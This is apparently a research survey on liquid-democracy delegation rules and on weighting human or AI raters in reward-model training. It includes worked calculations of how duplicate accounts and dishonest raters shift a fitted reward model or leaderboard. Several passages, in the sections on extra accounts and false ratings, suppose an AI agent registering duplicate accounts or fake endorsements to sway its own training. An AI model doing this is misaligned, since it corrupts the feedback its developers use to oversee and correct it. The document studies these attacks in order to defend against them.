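When $v$ votes directly, the casting voters who do not represent $v$ keep their weights. The representatives of $v$ are exactly the casting voters whom $v$ can reach along tight arrows, so no tight route to any other casting voter passes through $v$. The larger priced groups that contained $v$ disappear, but groups without $v$ keep their prices, so the routes to the other casting voters and their probabilities do not change. The total weight always equals the number of voters, so the combined weight of $v$ and the representatives also stays the same. The proof does not restrict how that combined weight is divided among them.

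### A voter who sides with one representative

Suppose Femi finds out that Dan is voting for Y and votes for Y too. Eve's first choice is now a casting voter, so Eve's whole vote goes to Femi. The weights follow from the published definition:

| | Femi delegates | Femi votes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 |
| Femi | – | 2 |
| Femi and both representatives | 4 | 4 |
| Femi and Dan | 2 | 3 |

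The total for Femi and both representatives is still 4, as the theorem guarantees. But the combined total for Femi and Dan has risen from 2 to 3, which turns a 2 to 2 tie into a 3 to 1 win for Y. The extra vote is made up of half of Femi's vote and half of Eve's, both of which used to go to Cleo.

The gain has a simple general formula. After $v$ switches to direct voting, all the votes that used to pass through $v$ stop there. Previously, a share $A_{v,s}$ of them would have gone on to $s$. Votes that do not pass through $v$ go where they went before. So $w(s) = w'(s) + A_{v,s}\,w'(v)$, and the joint gain of $v$ and $s$ is

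$$w'(v) + w'(s) - w(s) = (1 - A_{v,s})\,w'(v).$$

For Femi and Dan, this is ½ × 2 = 1. If Dan had been Femi's only representative, the share would have been 1 and the gain 0. A copy-robust rule for whole votes does not allow the manoeuvre because each voter has only one representative, so there is no second one to take weight from. The formula also shows that the split-vote version guarantees the count would remain 2 to 2 if Femi could cast half a ballot for X and half for Y, matching the proportions of the delegated vote. But a rater who has to say which answer is better cannot split a ballot this way.

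No other delegation rule could protect both pairs in this graph, Femi and Dan and Femi and Cleo. While Femi delegates, the pairs' weights are just Dan's and Cleo's weights, which add up to 4. When Femi votes directly, the weights of all three voters add up to 4. Adding the two pairs' weights counts Femi's weight, which is at least 1, twice, so the sum is at least 5. At least one pair must therefore gain weight.

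Under rules for whole votes, a pair can also gain when a voter votes directly, but the gain never has to count as copying. Under Borda branching with Eve higher on the priority list, Dan represents Femi, and the two of them gain nothing if Femi votes directly. Femi and Cleo's combined total rises from 1 to 3, but Cleo did not represent Femi, so this gain does not count as copying. Splitting the vote makes both Cleo and Dan Femi's representatives, so the pair that gains is now a voter and one of that voter's own representatives.

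Femi can turn a tie into a win just by finding out how a colleague will vote. Copy-robustness was meant to keep people from gaining influence this way, although one could argue that Femi is doing nothing wrong, since Femi is entitled to a whole vote and Eve listed Femi first.

The gain can be much larger when a delegate has followers. If 98 more raters list only Eve, there are 100 delegated votes while Femi delegates. Each splits in half, so Cleo and Dan have 51 votes each. If Femi votes directly, Eve's vote and the 98 followers' votes all go to Femi, who then has 100. Femi and Dan have 101 together, and Cleo has 1.

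A related guarantee has the same weakness. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved a split-vote version of the principle that a casting voter should not lose by receiving a vote. If a delegating voter drops out, nobody who did not represent that voter loses weight, and the representatives together lose at least one vote. A single representative can still gain. If Femi abstains in the graph with the 98 followers, Eve falls back on Cleo and brings all the followers. Cleo's weight rises from 51 to 100 and Dan's falls to 1, so Cleo is much worse off with Femi's half-vote than without it.

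### Other rules with the same properties

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin left open which other delegation rules have these properties. *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of 38 papers in the field by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, mentions no answer and no later work on the Random Walk Rule. The survey classes the rule's model as non-strategic, meaning the model assumes voters report their preferences truthfully. The model doesn't cover a choice like Femi's, between delegating and copying one representative.

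More recent papers use similar mathematics for different questions. *Propagational Proxy Voting* (2025) also treats delegation as a Markov chain that ends at fixed points, but in its basic model each vote goes undivided to a single target, and there are no rankings. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026), by Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and four other researchers, studies voters who each name one default delegate, so there are no first and second choices to decide between.

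Nobody appears to have proved that the Random Walk Rule is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of requirements. The closest result is in *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026). In its main model, each voter names at most one delegate and delegates with probability $p$, and a voter's power is their expected weight. A voter with two direct followers has a power of $1 + 2p$, while a voter at the end of a chain of two followers has $1 + p + p^2$. Power in this model equals Random Walk Decay, a quantity from network science based on a walk that may stop at any voter. The paper proves that this is the only measure of power that satisfies a particular list of requirements.

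The three requirements alone do not single out this rule, because stopping the walk at any fixed $\varepsilon$ also satisfies them. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, for example, the probabilities still depend only on ranks, so the rule is anonymous. A token that reaches a delegate continues as if it had started there, so the rule is confluent. If a casting voter does not represent $v$, no route from $v$ leads to them, and their weight stays the same when $v$ votes directly, so the rule is also copy-robust.

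Fixing $\varepsilon$ also makes the split easier to compute, since it takes a single system of linear equations. The disadvantage is that every casting voter whom $v$ can reach becomes a representative and gets some of $v$'s vote. If Femi votes directly and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one eleventh of Eve's vote goes to Cleo, even though Eve's first choice is available.

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the walk does not depend on the rankings, and Eve's vote splits evenly between Femi and Cleo. This rule is still anonymous, confluent and copy-robust, so a platform that wants raters' first choices to count for more than their second choices needs a further requirement.

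## How would delegated weights enter training on preference feedback?

Delegated weights would enter training through the loss, the quantity a developer minimises when fitting a reward model. Each judgement adds a term to the loss, and the developer could multiply that term by the number of votes the rater holds after delegation. No published system appears to have used liquid democracy to weight the human or AI raters whose judgements train a model. But researchers have trained models on judgements from raters of unequal weight, and simulations of delegation give some idea of how unequal the weights could become.

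### A loss with delegated weights

Suppose a platform sorts its questions into subjects such as medicine, law and history. In each subject, a rater either judges comparisons or lists acceptable delegates in order of preference. Ana could delegate medical questions to a nurse and legal questions to Ben, and judge history questions herself. Grossi and Nitsche list delegation by topic as a basic component of liquid democracy. Brill and colleagues mention that in LiquidFeedback, a delegation for a narrower area overrides a general one.

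When enough judgements have come in, the platform draws a delegation graph for each subject. Anyone who has judged comparisons in the subject is a casting voter, and a delegation rule such as the Random Walk Rule distributes everyone else's votes among them. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the resulting weight of rater $i$ in subject $t$, and let $N_{i,t}$ be the number of comparisons this rater has judged there. The loss is

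$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_t \sum_{i\in C_t} \frac{w_{i,t}}{N_{i,t}} \sum_{j\in J_{i,t}} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_j^+)-r(y_j^-))}}.$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of casting raters in the subject, $J_{i,t}$ is the set of comparisons that rater $i$ judged, $y_j^+$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_j^-$ is the other answer. $Z$ is the sum of all the weights. The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice, so the loss is small when the scores make the recorded choices probable, especially those of raters with large weights.

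*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses this loss, apart from the subjects and the source of the weights, to make a pool of raters more representative. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its weights come from sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. Each rater's weight is the probability that the lottery would put them on a panel resembling the US population. The paper uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Rater weights multiply the loss terms in DPO the same way they do in reward model training.

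Dividing by $N_{i,t}$ keeps prolific raters from dominating. Suppose Cleo has a weight of 2 and has judged 40 comparisons in a subject, while Dan has a weight of 3 and has judged 10. If the developer pools the comparisons, Cleo supplies 80% of the data. Multiplying each comparison by its rater's weight only reduces Cleo's share to 73% (80 of 110 units). With the division, Cleo's judgements together count for 2 and Dan's for 3, which match their delegated weights.

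Sana and colleagues tested their weights on PRISM, which yielded 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. The model trained with weighted raters beat the model trained on the whole unweighted pool 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6 to 53.4. A model trained on a single panel of 145 raters, drawn by the lottery, beat the same baseline 61.8% of the time. Selecting a panel therefore had a larger effect than gently reweighting the whole pool. Even the small effect of reweighting may not be due to the sortition weights alone, because the baseline also lacked the division by $N$.

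Copy-robustness carries over to this loss only partly. Suppose Ben's vote goes to Cleo under Borda branching, and Ben decides to copy Cleo's judgements instead. Their combined weight stays the same, and if Ben copies all 40 judgements, so does the loss. But if Ben copies just one, the division by $N$ puts Ben's entire weight on a single comparison of Ben's choice, whereas delegation spread it over all 40. A platform could prevent this by assigning comparisons at random and counting people as casting raters only after they have judged a minimum number of comparisons.

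### Missing names and lone raters

The usual methods of fitting a reward model leave out information that this loss requires. In the standard set-up that Procaccia and colleagues analyse, the training algorithm receives a pool of comparisons but no information about the annotators, not even their number. Sana and colleagues chose PRISM because it includes detailed information about raters, which is rare in public preference datasets. A delegation rule needs an account identifier on every comparison and a ranked list of delegates for every subject, but not a rater's age or religion. Brill and colleagues knew of no real-world data on ranked delegations, so they tested their rules on lists generated from social networks.

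Most comparisons also have very few raters. Procaccia and colleagues point out that a language model often writes two new answers for each comparison, so each answer appears in only one comparison. In PRISM, raters scored several answers within their own conversations, and Sana and colleagues turned those scores into pairs, so each pair reflects one person's opinion.

This is a reason to draw the delegation graph for a whole subject. If the platform drew a new graph for every comparison, then when only one person judged a comparison, they would receive every vote that could reach them, and all the other votes would be lost. Dividing by the total weight at that comparison would then cancel the effect of delegation, because a lone rater with 50 votes would contribute 50/50 = 1, the same as a lone rater with one vote.

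When raters overlap, weights for a whole subject give them the right influence over the subject but can give them the wrong influence on a particular pair. Suppose Cleo and Dan, whose delegated weights are 2 and 3, judge the same pair. Cleo prefers A and Dan prefers B. After the division, Cleo's judgement counts for 2/40 = 0.05 in the loss and Dan's for 3/10 = 0.3, six times as much. If there are no other data on the pair, the best-fitting lead for B is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8 points. With the delegated weights it would be $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4.

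Both are correct if all the casting raters in a subject judge the same comparisons. Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* proposes something close to this. Every evaluator assesses every candidate answer to a question, a voting tool combines the assessments into a collective decision, and the developer trains on the decisions. Delegated weights could then enter each vote directly. The main difficulty is cost, since 1,394 raters judging all 57,750 PRISM comparisons would make more than 80 million judgements. Delegation would reduce the number, because only the casting raters would read the answers, but the platform would still pay for many opinions on each question where it now pays for one.

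### Estimating weights from the ratings

A developer who has rater identifiers could also do without delegation and estimate from the data how much each rater should count. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1 for each rater $s$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(s \text{ prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

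A rater with $\beta_s = 1$ follows the ordinary model, one with $\beta_s = 0$ chooses at random, and one with $\beta_s = -1$ tends to pick the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the competences. Unlike Crowd-BT, an older method, it does not need some questions with known answers to get started. In experiments, it also performed well even with large numbers of spammers.

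A delegated weight can only make a rater's judgement count for more or less, whereas a negative competence $\beta_s$ reverses it. This helps against saboteurs, but the method has to identify them. As Shejole and colleagues note, multiplying all scores by a constant and dividing all competences by it leaves the fit unchanged. If the constant is −1, every good answer is scored as bad and every reliable rater is treated as a saboteur. When two camps contradict each other, the comparisons alone are therefore not enough to determine which camp is right.

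Other proposals rely on different evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, based on whether the annotator's answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead. A comparison with a weight of 1 counts normally, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and a lower weight reverses the recorded choice. This method doesn't require rater identifiers, but it works only if most comparisons are reliable.

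These methods work better for questions with a correct answer, where a rater who consistently disagrees with everyone else is probably careless or ignorant. On questions of taste or values, the same rater may belong to a minority, and a low competence score would discount a sincere opinion. Delegation avoids this problem because raters give up their votes voluntarily and choose who receives them. However, a delegation graph doesn't show whether the chosen delegate is competent.

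### Copied answers and dishonest raters

Procaccia and colleagues handle near-identical answers by weighting answers instead of raters. They treat every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer gives the copy and the original a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

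They proved that this method is robust to near-copies and illustrated it with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators, some of whom cared more about food, some about art and some about romance. With standard fitting, descriptions mentioning romance had the highest average score in the original data, but descriptions mentioning art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed.

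Answer weights don't protect against duplicate raters. In the earlier example of 100 raters, the 50 extra accounts add no new answers, so the answer weights stay the same and the fitted lead still drops to 0. A developer could use answer weights for the pairs and delegated weights to calculate each answer's share of support. This would protect against copied answers, but the 50 accounts would still have at least 50 votes.

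Raters may also lie about their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model raters who report whatever will bring the trained model closest to their own wishes. They prove that in the worst case, a single such rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, one rater disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about. The exaggeration gives the rater a large influence on the model.

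Without further assumptions, any training method that removes every incentive for raters to lie may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit with $k$ raters, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem about voting. Roughly, if raters can never gain by lying, the method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

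Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that gives raters little to gain by lying. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's data and takes the median of the raters' values for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the fits. If five raters' values for a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last rater reports 1,000. Delegated weights could enter here too, by counting each casting rater's value once for each vote the rater holds. A rater with more than half of the votes would then determine every median.

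The method needs a lot of data from each rater. The bound on what a liar can gain is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. PRISM has about 41 comparisons per rater, and computer representations of text often have thousands of features. With 4,000 features and 40 comparisons, the square root is 10, so the bound guarantees very little. The guarantee also assumes that each rater supplies one set of data, but an agent with several accounts would supply several.

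### The closest existing systems

The closest use of liquid democracy on language model output is for answering questions, not training. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions 128 times. They split each question's answers into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as a voter. Groups whose answers agreed kept most of their vote, while divided groups passed most of theirs to groups with similar reasoning. Delegation got 42.2% of the questions right, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the groups. On the harder questions, it corrected a wrong majority 366 times and overturned a correct one 185 times.

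The whole gain came from how much of its vote each group kept. Giving extra weight to apparently better delegates did not help, and in 11 of 25 configurations it made the results worse. This is discouraging for a rating platform, where much of the appeal of delegation is that votes can go to people who know more. But the groups were all samples from one model, so delegation between them could add less knowledge than delegation between people with different expertise.

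Liquid democracy has been used for longer to train groups of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024), the classifiers are the voters. When one delegates to another, it leaves the group and the other gains its weight. According to *Liquid Ensemble Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), a single round of delegation brings no significant benefit over ordinary groups, but repeated rounds during training can increase accuracy and greatly reduce the computation required. The accuracy of these classifiers is easy to measure because they learn from labelled examples, but a preference dataset has only its raters' opinions instead of such labels.

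AI systems already work as raters alongside or instead of people, with weights that come from sources other than delegation. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which human assessors accept or reject product labels. Once a model passes a quality check, it joins them with the same starting weight as a person. An assessor's weight rises after each vote with the consensus and falls after each vote against it, so the weight of anyone who agrees with it more often than not drifts towards the maximum. A model that is good at predicting the majority would end up with as much weight as the best human expert.

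In the blockchain network Bittensor, participants called validators score the work of AI systems. The network combines their scores using a median weighted by stake, the amount of the network's currency behind each validator (*Bittensor Protocol*, 2025). A validator's weight therefore depends on money, whereas a standard delegation rule starts every account with one vote.

Research on preference training often uses a single AI rater. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank the answers to each question five times and treated the rankings as repeated measurements by one judge. If the same five rankings came from five accounts on a rating platform, a delegation rule would count them as five raters' opinions.

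### Too much weight in a few hands

Delegation can leave a few raters with most of the influence, even if every account is genuine and every rater is honest. Brill and colleagues simulated their rules on 1,000 random networks of 1,000 voters, about 200 of whom voted directly. If those 200 shared the votes equally, each would have 0.5%. The table shows the average results for four of the rules. Chain length is the number of steps from a delegating voter to their representative.

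| Rule | Direct copy-robustness | Largest share of votes | Average chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | no | 2% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| MinSum | no | 2% | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Borda branching | yes | 8% | 4.5 | 19.3 |
| Depth-first | yes | 7% | 5.0 | 22.9 |

The two copy-robust rules concentrate votes the most. Both give first choices high priority, even when this makes the chains long, and long chains have more chances to merge. Two other rules, which are not copy-robust, came in between, with largest shares of 5%. On a network of 63,731 Facebook users, the largest share under either copy-robust rule was about 1%, which is still hundreds of votes. The longest chains there had more than 30 steps, and it is doubtful how much trust remains after that many.

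These simulations did not include the Random Walk Rule. The rule averages the tied results of Borda branching, so its largest share cannot exceed the average of their largest shares. Splitting votes therefore helps spread weight when there are many ties, but it does not reduce the share of a delegate whom every tied result favours.

When delegations concentrate on a few people, the outcome depends on whether those people vote. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated delegation using ballots from 20 real votes on city budgets. The less engaged half of the voters delegated to the most engaged tenth, and then the 30% of delegates with the most delegations failed to vote. When each voter had named only one delegate, 26.4% of all ballots went uncounted. When voters had ranked backup delegates and a personal ballot to fall back on, 3.0% went uncounted, all of them the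 missing delegates' own ballots.

Most of the reduction in loss came from the fallback ballots. In a separate simulation based on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, backups alone reduced the loss from 30.2% to 20.8%, and fallback ballots reduced it to 2.7%. Backups helped even less when voters could see who was already popular and chose the same people. When this herding was strong, the loss was 50.6% with single delegates and 41.5% with backups. A rating platform could not easily copy the fallback ballot, because raters would have to read and judge the answers themselves, which is the work they delegated to avoid.

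Delegates often miss votes. A study of 18 blockchain organisations that use liquid democracy found that delegates took part in only about 33% of votes, according to PolicyEd, an educational site on public policy.

Delegates who do vote may not represent the people who delegated to them. In the Aarau simulation, Li and Pournaras measured how closely each result matched the one in which everybody votes. When the less expert half abstained, the agreement was 0.847. When they delegated to experts who voted according to their own preferences, agreement fell to 0.825, partly because the experts were older and cared less about some of the projects that the delegating voters supported. Agreement rose to 0.908 when delegates cast the average ballot of the people they represented, but raters choosing between two answers cannot cast an average ballot.

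AI delegates could concentrate votes further. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent could accumulate delegations from many users, and Li and Pournaras add that one failure or bias in a model would then affect every vote that passes through it. Suppose that, of 1,000 accounts, one belongs to an AI model, 600 delegate to that model, and 399 belong to people who judge every comparison themselves. The model then has 601 votes. If it prefers B and all 399 people prefer A, B still leads by $\ln(601/399)$, or about 0.4 points. Li and Pournaras measure concentration by the effective number of delegates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the vote. In this example it is less than 3, although 400 raters cast votes. Backups don't help, because a biased model still votes and backups take over only when a delegate is absent.

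A platform might respond by capping the weight of any one rater, but a cap undoes copy-robustness. Suppose Cleo has 20 votes, 10 of which come through Ben, and the cap is 10. Cleo's judgements then count for 10 votes. If Ben stops delegating and copies Cleo's judgements, each of them has 10 votes, so the same judgements count for 20.

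## What happens to the weights when one agent registers more accounts?

Under every standard delegation rule, including copy-robust ones, each extra account gives the agent who registers it one more vote. Neither Brill and colleagues nor Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin discuss duplicate accounts, so the calculations below follow from their definitions but do not appear in their papers.

### Ten raters and five duplicates

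Suppose ten raters compare two answers and all vote directly. Seven prefer A, and three, including an AI agent, prefer B. The agent then registers five more accounts, which also vote directly for B. The weight of a voter who votes directly is 1 plus any votes that delegating voters pass on. Nobody delegates here, so all fifteen accounts have a weight of 1, and B wins by 8 to 7, although none of the original raters has changed their mind.

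The agent could instead have the five duplicates delegate to its original account. That account then has a weight of 1 + 5 = 6. With the 2 votes from B's other supporters, B again wins by 8 to 7. The result is the same if two duplicates vote and three delegate. The agent can waste its duplicates' votes only by letting them delegate in a circle or to somebody who abstains.

A delegation rule moves votes between accounts, so the weights add up to the number of accounts that can reach a casting voter. This total rises from 10 to 15 when the agent registers its duplicates. The agent's relative weight rises from 10% to 40%, and the relative weight of A's seven supporters falls from 70% to 47%. Li and Pournaras likewise define a delegate's weight as the number of voters whose delegation path ends at that delegate. The voters in their system are pseudonymous identities such as blockchain addresses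 or public keys, so an agent with six keys counts as six voters.

In general, suppose that $a$ raters prefer A, a smaller number $b$ prefer B, and a supporter of B adds $k$ duplicates. B then wins if

$$b + k > a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k > a - b.$$

In the example, the fourth duplicate produces a tie and the fifth reverses the result. The number of duplicates needed depends only on the margin, so five would also overturn a majority of 5,002 to 4,998. If some honest raters delegate, the same condition holds with $a$ and $b$ as the total votes on each side after delegation.

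### What copy-robustness guarantees

Copy-robustness concerns the agent's choice between voting with a duplicate account and delegating its vote. If a duplicate votes directly instead of delegating to the original account, the original's weight falls from 6 to 5 and the duplicate has a weight of 1, so their combined weight is still 6.

Under a rule that is not copy-robust, the agent can sometimes gain from this switch. Suppose the group uses breadth-first delegation, and an eleventh rater, who is honest, lists one of the duplicates first and a supporter of A second. While the duplicate delegates to the original account, the eleventh vote goes to A's supporter, who is one step away. Once the duplicate votes directly, it is also one step away, and it gets the vote because the rater listed it first. Under depth-first delegation, which is copy-robust in such cases, the switch makes no difference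 because the agent gets the eleventh vote either way.

To make duplicates useless, a rule would have to meet a different requirement. Let $w$ be the weight of the agent's only account before the agent registers any duplicates, and let $w'_0, \dots, w'_k$ be the weights of the original and the $k$ duplicates afterwards. The agent gains no weight if

$$w = w'_0 + w'_1 + \dots + w'_k.$$

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 6. No standard rule can make them equal, because every casting account has a weight of at least 1, so $k+1$ casting accounts have a total weight of at least $k+1$.

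Copy-robustness does not imply this requirement, because it only compares graphs with the same accounts, here two graphs of 15. Detecting the manipulation requires comparing the graph of 15 accounts with the graph of 10. A rule can therefore be copy-robust and still give the agent a vote for each new account.

### The effect on the reward model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) uses a form of the Bradley–Terry model in which A's lead is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If this pair is the only data and all votes count equally, the fitted lead is therefore $\ln(a/(b+k))$.

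| Duplicates | Votes for A and B | Agent's share of votes | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–3 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 7–4 | 18% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 7–5 | 25% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 7–6 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 7–7 | 36% | 0 |
| 5 | 7–8 | 40% | −0.13 |
| 14 | 7–17 | 63% | −0.89 |

Five duplicates change A's lead from $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, to $\ln(7/8)$, or about −0.13, which puts B ahead. With 14, B leads by more than A did at the start. A would still win a majority vote if the agent had three duplicates, but in a reward model the first duplicate already removes about a third of A's lead.

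The usual way of fitting a reward model does not correct for duplicate accounts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are independent and that it makes no difference which annotator gave them, and notes that the assumptions often fail in practice. Six votes from one agent are not independent, yet they make the fit look more certain. The standard error of the lead is roughly $\sqrt{1/a + 1/(b+k)}$, which falls from 0.69 to 0.52 when the five duplicates vote, although they add no new judgement.

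Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured this kind of false certainty. Language model agents wrote reports based on the same evidence, and one method for combining the reports treated them as independent. The method's estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. The problem disappeared when the reports came from enough separate pieces of evidence.

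A loss with delegated weights can make duplicate accounts more valuable, because it divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they have judged. An agent that judges 60 comparisons gets 1 vote in total if it submits them from one account, but 6 if it submits ten from each of six accounts. If the developer pooled all comparisons instead, how the agent divided them among accounts would make no difference. The agent could still gain influence by judging more comparisons, but it would have to do the extra work.

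### Why anonymity makes the problem worse

An anonymous rule cannot give duplicates less than a full vote without also penalising genuine newcomers. Suppose five new people join and vote for B, instead of the agent registering five duplicates. The delegation graph again has 15 accounts and no arrows, so renaming five accounts turns one graph into the other, and an anonymous rule must give the five people the same weights as the five duplicates. The same is true if the five accounts delegate to the agent, whether they are duplicates or people who trust its judgement. B's 8 to 7 win is fair if the accounts belong to five people and a manipulation if they belong to the agent, but the rule receives the same graph in both cases.

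In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) assume in their voting model that no rule can distinguish fake voters from genuine voters who take part.

Giving up anonymity is not enough to solve the problem. With Borda branching, for example, a platform could put the oldest accounts at the top of the priority list. But the list affects only where delegated votes go, so a duplicate that votes directly keeps its own vote. To discount duplicates, the platform would have to change the starting weights, perhaps by giving unknown accounts a weight of zero.

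Anonymity alone doesn't let an agent gain from duplicate accounts. A rule that always chose A would be anonymous, and duplicates couldn't affect it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that any voting rule that is false-name-proof and also encourages people to take part must be anonymous. The agent gains because standard delegation rules give every account a vote, and an anonymous rule must treat duplicates like any other account.

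### Would honest raters delegate to unknown accounts?

The best defence of delegation is that influence depends on trust. Honest raters delegate to people whose judgement they know, so newly registered accounts should attract no votes. To see how far this helps, we can divide the agent's weight into two parts:

$$W = (1 + k) + D,$$

where $1+k$ is the number of votes that come with the agent's own accounts and $D$ is the number it receives from honest raters. Caution can keep $D$ at 0, but it has no effect on $k$. In the ten-rater example, nobody delegates to the agent or its duplicates, and B still wins.

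The defence works for delegated votes. Under the Random Walk Rule, an honest rater's vote cannot reach the agent if neither the rater nor any delegate along the way lists one of the agent's accounts. That is harder to ensure over the longer chains that copy-robust rules tend to produce. If each step had an independent 2% chance of leading to a duplicate, the agent would receive about 3% of delegated votes under breadth-first delegation and almost 10% under depth-first delegation, given the average chain lengths in the simulations by Brill and colleagues.

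Duplicates can also make an agent look trustworthy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that uses three of its identities to report good experiences with a fourth. On a rating platform with public delegations, five duplicates that delegate to the original account would make it look popular. Li and Pournaras cite randomised experiments in which visible popularity attracted further endorsements, so a larger $k$ could lead to a larger $D$. Their system hides delegations until the count, which removes this signal, but the duplicates still have their own votes.

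Raters may also find it hard to tell how many independent agents they are choosing from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person. Some people may have good reasons to run several agents, but a rater there could not assume that each account represented a separate judge.

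Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar (2024), in *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains*, examine delegation when voters cannot tell accounts apart and choose among them at random. In many blockchains, votes depend on stake, so an agent that splits its stake among many accounts gets no extra votes from its stake. But each account is as likely as any other to receive delegated votes, so with enough accounts the agent would very probably receive almost all the delegated votes.

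The two kinds of gain are easier to compare if the ten who vote are joined by 30 honest raters who delegate. In the table, every person starts with one vote or an equal stake, and the agent's duplicates vote directly.

| Agent's accounts | Starting weight | Honest delegations | Agent's own votes | Borrowed votes, on average | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per account | at random | 1 | 3 | 10% |
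| 6 | 1 per account | at random | 6 | 12 | 40% |
| 6 | 1 per account | none to the agent | 6 | 0 | 13.3% |
| 6 | by stake | at random | 1 | 12 | 32.5% |
| 6 | by stake | none to the agent | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |

If votes depend on stake, honest raters can remove the whole benefit of duplicate accounts by delegating carefully. But the agent keeps the five extra votes if every account starts with one vote, no matter how carefully honest raters delegate.

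Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a system that cannot prevent such attacks should prohibit delegation. On a rating platform with one vote per account, a ban would remove only the delegated votes. The ten-rater example has no honest delegations, so B would still lead by 8 to 7 under a ban.

Banning delegation could even make the attack easier, because delegation also preserves the votes of honest raters who would otherwise abstain. Suppose four of A's seven supporters don't have time to read the answers. Without delegation, the vote is tied at 3 to 3, and a single duplicate lets B win. If the four delegate to the other supporters of A, A leads by 7 to 3 and the agent again needs five duplicates. Meir and colleagues also point out that, in a choice between two options, if passive voters delegate to somebody who shares their view, the result is the same as if everyone had voted, but fake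 accounts can still interfere.

The agent must register one more account for each honest vote that delegation preserves for A. This is a weak deterrent for AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that their capabilities can be duplicated at almost no cost and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct from one another.

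## How few false ratings change a result, and have AI agents supplied them?

In simulations, a few hundred false votes moved a model up a leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. In training experiments, 100 false ratings changed which statements a small model picked as true. Outside these experiments, people have registered hundreds of thousands of AI agents, and large numbers of agents have worked together without permission. But no published case appears to show a model opening extra accounts to influence its own training.

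### Votes added to a leaderboard

Most of the research concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Of the platforms researchers have studied closely, it most resembles a rating platform with open registration, because it is open to the public.

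Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes would change the ranking. Both added simulated votes to about 1.7 million past ones offline, so neither affected the real leaderboard. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the simulated attacker recognised a favoured model 95% of the time and voted for it whenever it did. It took 381 votes to lift Llama 13B from 129th to 125th, and 3,127 to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first.

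Low-ranked models are easier to move partly because they usually have fewer votes. Llama 13B had 2,443 votes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703. Suppose each had won half of its comparisons, against equally strong opponents whose scores stay fixed. A hundred extra wins would then raise Llama 13B's score by about 0.08 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 0.004.

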